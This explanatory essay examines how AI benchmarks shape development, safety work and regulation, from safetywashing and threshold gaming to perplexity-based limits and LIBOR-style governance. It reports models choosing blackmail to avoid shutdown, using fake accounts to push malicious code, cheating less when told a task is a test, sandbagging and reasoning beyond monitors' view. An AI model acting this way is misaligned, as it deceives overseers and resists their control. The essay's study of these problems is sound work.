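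OpenAI comes closest to deciding what its rivals test their models on. It created or helped create three of the 15 most popular benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MMMLU and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Google helped write a fourth, IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Other developers were free to ignore all four, so the two companies' influence depended on rivals finding the tests useful or customers asking for the scores.

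Each developer has much more control over its own direction. It doesn't have to announce the tests its engineers run every day, and the people who choose those tests probably influence its next model more than anyone who creates a public benchmark.

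## What do benchmarks do to work on AI safety?

A safety benchmark tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. A typical one gives the model several hundred dangerous requests, such as one for instructions on making a poison, and counts how many it refuses. Safety benchmarks have led people to work on at least one neglected problem, but they cover some harms far better than others, and a model can score well on them without being safer.

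### Which harms have tests

Safety tests multiplied after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Nine date from 2020 or earlier, and 59 from 2024.

| Subject | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of harm at once | 53 |
| Bias against social groups | 33 |
| One specific problem, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 25 |
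| Moral and social values | 23 |
| Other, such as data for filtering chats | 10 |

Of the 144 datasets, 112 are for evaluation only, and just six consist of good conversations for models to learn from. Researchers who publish their data have therefore worked more on measuring safety than on improving it, though AI developers may hold a lot of private training data.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test for known harms with fixed triggers, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Only two looked for problems that nobody had foreseen. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model answers a single message, so the test can't detect harm that develops over weeks, such as a lonely user coming to depend on a chatbot.

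Most of the benchmarks (79%) also reduce safety to a pass rate, which ignores how common or serious each harm is. To account for how common it is, Yu and colleagues suggest this calculation:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But in real use, people ask for sexual content about 120 times as often as they ask about self-harm. By the formula, 100,000 ordinary requests would produce about 900 harmful answers on sexual content and about one on self-harm, though that one could still matter more than the 900. (Yu and colleagues report a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

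Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5%), so a pass rate would have shown no difference between them. But the estimated harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use it.

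Effects on jobs, habits or public debate are harder to score. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) argues that benchmarks can capture what a model produces but not what people later do because of it, and that researchers have to study this where people actually use AI. Tests of hacking avoid this problem because a computer can check whether a model has broken into a practice network, but tests of manipulation still face it. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, it used simulated people as targets. A version of the model without refusal training scored high enough to cause concern, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because no real people were involved.

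Tests for AI agents have similar gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that nine of 40 benchmarks mainly cover the risks of several agents working together. All nine use closed test environments, and none tests how failures spread between agents in real use.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reports that six widely used benchmarks contain no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research. This is a small sample, and most of the six are general benchmarks such as MMLU. Specialists do test for some of these abilities, and METR's tasks, for instance, include AI research.

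Some harms get little attention even though they are easy to measure. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with their models, using a scale of 0 to 3 for how much detail each report gave on seven social effects. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Only 8% of the reports covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers used to report energy use and emissions in some detail, but the average grade for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. One person at a developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect the business or satisfy a regulator.

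Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people and based their grades on what developers publish, which may be less than what developers test. Still, the decline in environmental reporting is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

None of these reviews measures money or staff time, so they can't show whether safety research concentrates on the harms that have tests. The growing number of datasets is a sign of effort, but people may write tests for a harm because they already work on it. Public competition probably adds little pressure to work on safety, since the release announcements that Baack and colleagues collected featured no safety benchmarks.

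### When a more capable model looks safer

Suppose an honesty benchmark asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A larger model is more likely to know that it doesn't, so it gets a better honesty score even though nobody has made it more honest. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to passing off this kind of ordinary progress as progress on safety. The paper tried to measure how many benchmarks allow it.

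They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, such as MMLU and school mathematics, and combined each model's results into one capability score:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is how far the model is above or below the average on a test, in standard deviations, and w is the test's weight. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, which chooses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to one. The single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

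They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings. When no models tie, the correlation is

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. In the following results, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

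| Safety test | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Pleasing users | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
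| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top four safety tests were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it, like GPQA, to study how people could supervise AI. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability.

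When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a developer can improve them just by training a larger model. Google DeepMind, for example, reported results on one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety measure. The questions in that part can be answered from the text provided, and BBQ includes them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on that part had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Researchers applying for grants face a similar temptation, because calling ordinary capability work "safety" may get it funded.

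A property can matter for safety even if it correlates strongly with general capabilities. If larger models give fewer false medical answers, their users are safer, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models get larger. That is a good argument about which research to fund next, but a weaker one against testing these properties at all.

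Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model, which keeps general capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

The correlations are rough because they come from 26 models. The figure of 0.62 for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The models ranged from very small ones to some of the best open models of the time, and the correlations would probably be weaker among a few top models of similar capability. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since scoring models by coin toss would give a correlation near zero.

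Some of the figures may also be out of date. In a 2024 study of 26 models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, but Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Comparing two models can't overturn the trend, though it suggests that developers can reverse such a trend by working on the problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and Prandi and colleagues cite the 2024 study, but neither repeats it on newer models.

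### Training for a safety test

Anthropic's blackmail test prompted work on a neglected problem, and the company's first attempt at a fix shows what can go wrong when developers train for a safety test. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which a model works as an agent in a fictional setting and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. One of the company's researchers later said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

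*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to a gap in training. The great majority of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. Anthropic changed the training, and its summary of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test. The company might have found the gap anyway, because its assessment of the Claude 4 models had turned up other safety problems. But the test gave it a specific failure to investigate and a number to reduce.

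The researchers first generated scenarios like those in the test, in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

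However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. The method is counterperformative in MacKenzie's terms, because it makes a low blackmail rate a less reliable sign of how the model behaves elsewhere.

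Another kind of training generalized better. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on them also did best overall on a separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered. Without a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

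These are Anthropic's own experiments on older models. The researchers also tried many sets of training data and compared them partly by their test results, so the test influenced the training even when no training example resembled it. The separate audit is therefore more convincing. Other developers could also use one safety test to guide training and keep another that nobody uses to choose between versions.

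### Models that recognise a test

Law schools changed their behaviour because a magazine was ranking them. A model that recognises a test can also change its behaviour, even if its developer never intended it to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or from real use (333). The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

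A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. Anthropic likewise found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5.

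Newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also avoided most of the other traps peralice set, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so peralice calls the results tentative.

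Anthropic's figures also suggest that newer models react more to being tested. According to an analysis of internal activity, treating the situation as a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model might behave better in a test because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

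Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

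More training for the test won't solve this problem, because once a developer has trained a model to a perfect score, the score can't show whether the model always behaves well or only when a situation looks like a test.

### Do tests of dangerous abilities help to build them?

People who test whether a model can break into a computer network usually want to be warned if it can. But a developer could use the same test as a training environment and produce a model that is better at hacking.

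The results for WMDP suggest that dangerous knowledge grows even without a benchmark for developers to train towards. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could be useful for attacks. More capable models knew more of the answers in all three subjects. Ren and colleagues scored wrong answers as safer, so the correlations between capability and safety score were negative, between −0.81 and −0.88. WMDP came out in March 2024, too late for developers to have trained most of the 26 models towards it, so the knowledge was probably a by-product of general training.

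The worry that tests of dangerous abilities will help developers build them is more serious for hacking than for biological weapons. Companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software, so a developer has a commercial reason to train for it, and a good test makes that easier. Few legitimate customers need a model that can design a pathogen, although medical research requires some of the same knowledge. Developers also use scores on these tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, which gives them a reason to keep the scores low. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues describe a developer training on a test of dangerous abilities to raise its score.

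Researchers can also use these tests to make models less dangerous. For instance, they use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. But a model that still has the knowledge may get a low score by deliberately answering wrongly, which is known as sandbagging.

Tests of dangerous abilities probably do more good than harm. General training seems to increase these abilities whether or not anyone tests for them, and a developer that wanted a model that was better at hacking could write its own practice tasks. Without the tests, other people would find out about the danger later.

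## What happens when a score triggers a rule or a limit?

A developer normally gains from a high benchmark score, but may gain from a low one if a high score brings legal duties, delays or a ban on further training. It can get a low score by building a weaker model or by making a model look weaker than it is. Legislators and companies have already tied rules to test results, and since November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have been arguing over how to set a limit on AI development.

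### Just above and just below the line

Suppose a law requires outside testing and extra security, which together cost $20 million per model, for any model that scores 70 or more on a benchmark. Each point of real ability brings the developer $1 million in sales. A developer whose model would score 71 has three choices.

| Choice | Real ability | Reported score | Sales | Cost of duties | Left over |
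|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the score honestly | 71 | 71 | $71m | $20m | $51m |
| Weaken the model | 69 | 69 | $69m | – | $69m |
| Weaken only the test result | 71 | 69 | $71m | – | $71m |

An honest developer wouldn't have $69 million left over again until its model scored 89. Legislators may be happy for developers to weaken their models to stay below the threshold. But a developer earns more by lowering only its test score, and the public then gets the more capable model without any of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

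A developer can weaken a result by allowing the model fewer attempts, giving it a poor harness, or testing an early version. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* mentions research showing that developers can program a model to sandbag. A developer could also split a product among several models that each stay below the threshold.

Choosing which test to report can also keep a model below a limit, even when every test is fair. A model that can answer 71% of all possible questions has about a 30% chance of scoring below 70% on a random set of 500. If the law accepts any one of three such tests, the chance that at least one score falls below 70% is about 65%.

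Both kinds of response are well known outside AI. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that French companies cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour laws start to apply. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. There is no comparable evidence yet that AI developers hold scores down to avoid a rule, but few rules so far have depended on a score alone. Developers also have less reason to hold a score down when customers look at the same test, because they can't easily advertise a higher score than they report to the regulator.

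### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act names benchmarks among the ways to judge this, but sets no pass mark. It does set a number for computing power, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is

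training calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it.

Benchmarks matter mainly when someone disputes what the computing figure implies. The European Commission can classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII of the Act lists benchmark results among the factors it should consider. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Low scores would help that argument, which gives developers their clearest reason under the Act to want them.

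Developers can understate a model's ability more easily than the computing power used to train it. The Act counts all the computing used in training, including fine-tuning, so a developer gains nothing by dividing the training into stages. But the total becomes a worse guide to ability over time, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing, as Epoch AI points out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those models may still be above the EU's threshold, but California's 2025 law on frontier models applies only above 10²⁶, so some of the year's strongest models may have fallen outside it without anyone trying to avoid it.

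The Act has different rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that level and how they measured it. Developers therefore want high scores, which creates a risk that they will choose a lenient measure. For example, if an employer rejects 95% of applicants, a system that rejects everyone agrees with the employer 95% of the time. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

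### A threshold in a company's own rules

AI developers have also written their own rules about which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, called the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

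OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The institute thinks its result supports OpenAI's rating.

Turning a result like this into a rating takes judgment. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. A company that wanted a lower rating could emphasize the lack of defenders, or give more weight to a test that included them.

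OpenAI chose the highest rating anyway, which counts against the prediction that developers will always play down dangerous abilities. But the rating may have hurt OpenAI less than a legal threshold would. The rating didn't stop OpenAI from selling GPT-6.2 Astra, and it also shows security companies that the model is very good at finding flaws. OpenAI writes the thresholds, assigns the rating and decides which safeguards are sufficient. Under the 2025 framework, it can even relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

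### Perplexity as a speed limit

That last provision reflects a common worry among developers that a company which limits itself will fall behind those that don't. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits for all the leading developers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, began the discussion on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

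In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure perplexity, researchers take the pretrained model and some text it hasn't seen, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

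Pachocki chose this measure because, in his view, most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He also published OpenAI's results. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. She calls these figures perplexity, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so they must be losses.

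On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could still hold a company back for a long time. But developers have no reason to change what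 they do until someone sets a specific number.

### What loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to basing a limit on it.

One objection is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with a capability score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. The figures come from Faisal and the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026).

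| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140, despite almost identical losses. A low loss therefore suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may also be.

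Pachocki had conceded much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists progress outside pretraining among four difficulties that Pachocki raised himself. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

### How to look worse at prediction

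Kaplan also argues that a developer could raise its model's loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It can be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z.

A developer could evade a limit with a much smaller change. Suppose one token in a thousand is a rare word, and the developer makes its model so unlikely to write that word that the loss on it rises by 100. The average loss then rises by 100/1,000 = 0.1. On OpenAI's scale, that would take a model from 0.80 to 0.90, about the level of GPT-4o, and users would hardly notice.

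Innocent choices also affect the number. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that developers cut text into tokens in different ways. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.9 per token, its total loss is 225. A model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 200 tokens has an average loss of 1.125. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

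Deliberate tricks are harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out any hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks, but think it may be unclear whether some changes count as cheating, for example if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

### Would a limit push developers towards reinforcement learning?

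Kaplan's remaining objection is that a rule limiting only pretraining would change how developers build AI. He expects companies to respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. The limit would then be counterperformative in MacKenzie's sense, because more of each model's ability would come from training that the loss doesn't measure, making the loss a worse guide to ability.

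The effect of a limit has to be compared with what developers would do without one, and they have already moved towards reinforcement learning on their own. According to thezvi, the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. This shows that developers can make rapid progress without lowering the loss, but not that a limit would make them rely on reinforcement learning more than they already do.

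Still, a limit would free computing power and staff that now go into pretraining, and reinforcement learning is the obvious place to use them. The effect would be smaller if further gains from reinforcement learning depend on better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues consider that uncertain, but think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for developers to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human.

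Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides the best estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He studied 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

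Ivanov's models come from a period without a limit, and he isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. If Kaplan is right about how developers would respond, the estimate of 6.9 points is too low for a world with a limit. If the extra effort raised the figure to 10 points a year, for example, the limit would slow progress by only a quarter.

It is less clear whether more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous. According to ifeng Tech, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That is a good reason to fix the environments, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is riskier than the pretraining it would replace. Researchers are still working out which pressures in reinforcement learning make bad traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*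 (2026) addresses this question.

Better pretraining has its own risk, because it may make models harder to monitor. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A limit on loss would slow this down. Kaplan is probably right about which way a limit would push developers, but he understates the risks of pretraining when he compares it with reinforcement learning.

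According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic warned in its reply that companies could spend the waiting time under a limit finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues share this worry. If companies store up improvements for a year and the limit then loosens, or one company breaks it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would also limit research on pretraining methods. Still, they think a limit on perplexity alone would be better than none if a reasonable third party administered it, because the extra time would be useful and developers could add other measures later.

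### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan doesn't reject limits. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants developers to track loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

Together these measures would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5, but developers would still have an incentive to score low. A developer can lower a benchmark result at least as easily as it can raise a loss. The capability score in Kaplan's comparison is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic adapted it from Epoch AI's public index, but according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the adapted score relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public scores. The model itself might also deliberately underperform in tests of whether it can evade monitoring.

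Both companies worry that AI could start improving itself faster than people can supervise. The measure closest to this worry is how much AI speeds up AI research, but that is hard to determine. METR had unusually extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The published version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Rival developers would therefore have to accept a limit based on this measure without seeing much of the evidence for it.

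## How could the making and use of benchmarks be governed?

Some of the general rules for financial benchmarks would also suit AI tests. Regulators wrote those rules after banks manipulated LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which measured the banks' own borrowing costs and set the interest on roughly $300 trillion of loans and other contracts.

### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to measure the interest rate a large bank would pay to borrow from another bank. Every working day, each bank on a panel told the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, what rate it thought it would have to pay. The association discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. A bank could submit a figure without having borrowed anything.

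Discarding the highest and lowest submissions made cheating harder but didn't prevent it. Suppose eight banks submit 2.96%, 2.97%, 2.98%, 2.99%, 3.01%, 3.02%, 3.03% and 3.04%. The middle four average 3%. If the bank at 3.02% submits 2.90% instead, the association discards that answer, but the average of the middle four still falls to 2.9875%. A trader who owes LIBOR on $10 billion then saves about $312,000 over three months.

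Traders did ask colleagues for figures that suited them. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, some banks also submitted low figures because a high one would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them. American and British regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion between June 2012 and February 2013, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators.

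### What the reforms changed

British officials recommended regulating both LIBOR submissions and the body that collected them, and replacing the bankers' association, according to Mondaq's *IOSCO Consultation Report on Financial Benchmarks*. UNSW's *IOSCO publishes Principles for Financial Benchmarks* reports that the exchange company NYSE Euronext won the contract to replace the association. From April 2013, lying to influence LIBOR was a specific crime in Britain.

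IOSCO set out 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They are recommendations, and administrators are supposed to publish how far they comply and explain any departures. The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, made similar duties law. Under it, banks and funds in the EU may use only benchmarks that appear on an official register or come from a registered administrator. Supervisors can also order banks to keep submitting data to a benchmark that markets can't do without.

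Better rules couldn't save LIBOR, because it was based on too few loans. A 2014 review of three interest-rate administrators concluded that they needed further reform, particularly of their data, according to the financial news site Mondo Visione. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then ran the British regulator, said that the banks behind one of the daily LIBOR rates had made only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. Regulators therefore moved markets to rates based on actual transactions. The American one, SOFR, is based on more than $1 trillion a day in overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Banks stopped submitting figures for dollar LIBOR in June 2023.

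SOFR is much harder to manipulate than LIBOR, but it also measures something different. LIBOR included the risk that the borrowing bank would fail. That risk hardly matters for SOFR, which is based on overnight loans backed by government bonds. The reformers got better data partly by changing what they measured. AI evaluators face the same temptation, because it is easier to check whether a program runs than whether a model gave a grieving person good advice.

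### Which duties fit AI tests

| Duty | What IOSCO asks of an administrator | Does it fit an AI test? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclose them, and don't tie staff pay to the benchmark's level | Yes, and disclosure costs little |
| Method | Publish it, and explain important changes | Partly, because publishing the questions can spoil the test |
| Data | Base the benchmark on an active market with real transactions | Rarely, because most abilities have no market price |
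| Audit | Let an independent auditor check compliance, and keep records for five years | Yes, if the auditor can see secret questions |
| Retirement | Plan for the benchmark's end and help users switch | Yes, but AI tests wear out much faster |

A rule on conflicts of interest would have required Epoch AI to tell FrontierMath's contributors that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. The duty to use transaction data is the hardest to apply to AI benchmarks. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come closest to meeting it, since a client paid for each one, but people still have to judge whether an AI agent's version is as good as the freelancer's.

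AI developers can also distort a test without lying, because training a model for the test can make its score meaningless. A banker who submitted a false rate, by contrast, made a false statement, and investigators could find the emails in which a trader had asked for it. A law against false statements might reach a company that entered a special version of its model on a leaderboard and passed it off as the public one, but it wouldn't cover ordinary training for the test.

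Financial regulators also had power over the users of benchmarks, since they could tell banks and funds which ones to use. Anyone can quote an MMLU score without a licence, so governments have similar power over the users of AI benchmarks only where a law or public contract relies on a test, as parts of the EU's AI Act may come to do.

IOSCO wanted lighter rules for small and new financial benchmarks, to avoid keeping newcomers out. The EU went further and, from January 2026, exempted most smaller benchmarks. AI needs a similar distinction. A test that appears in half of all launch announcements should probably have an auditor, but a doctoral student who publishes a test of birdsong recognition shouldn't have to hire one.

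### Hiding the questions

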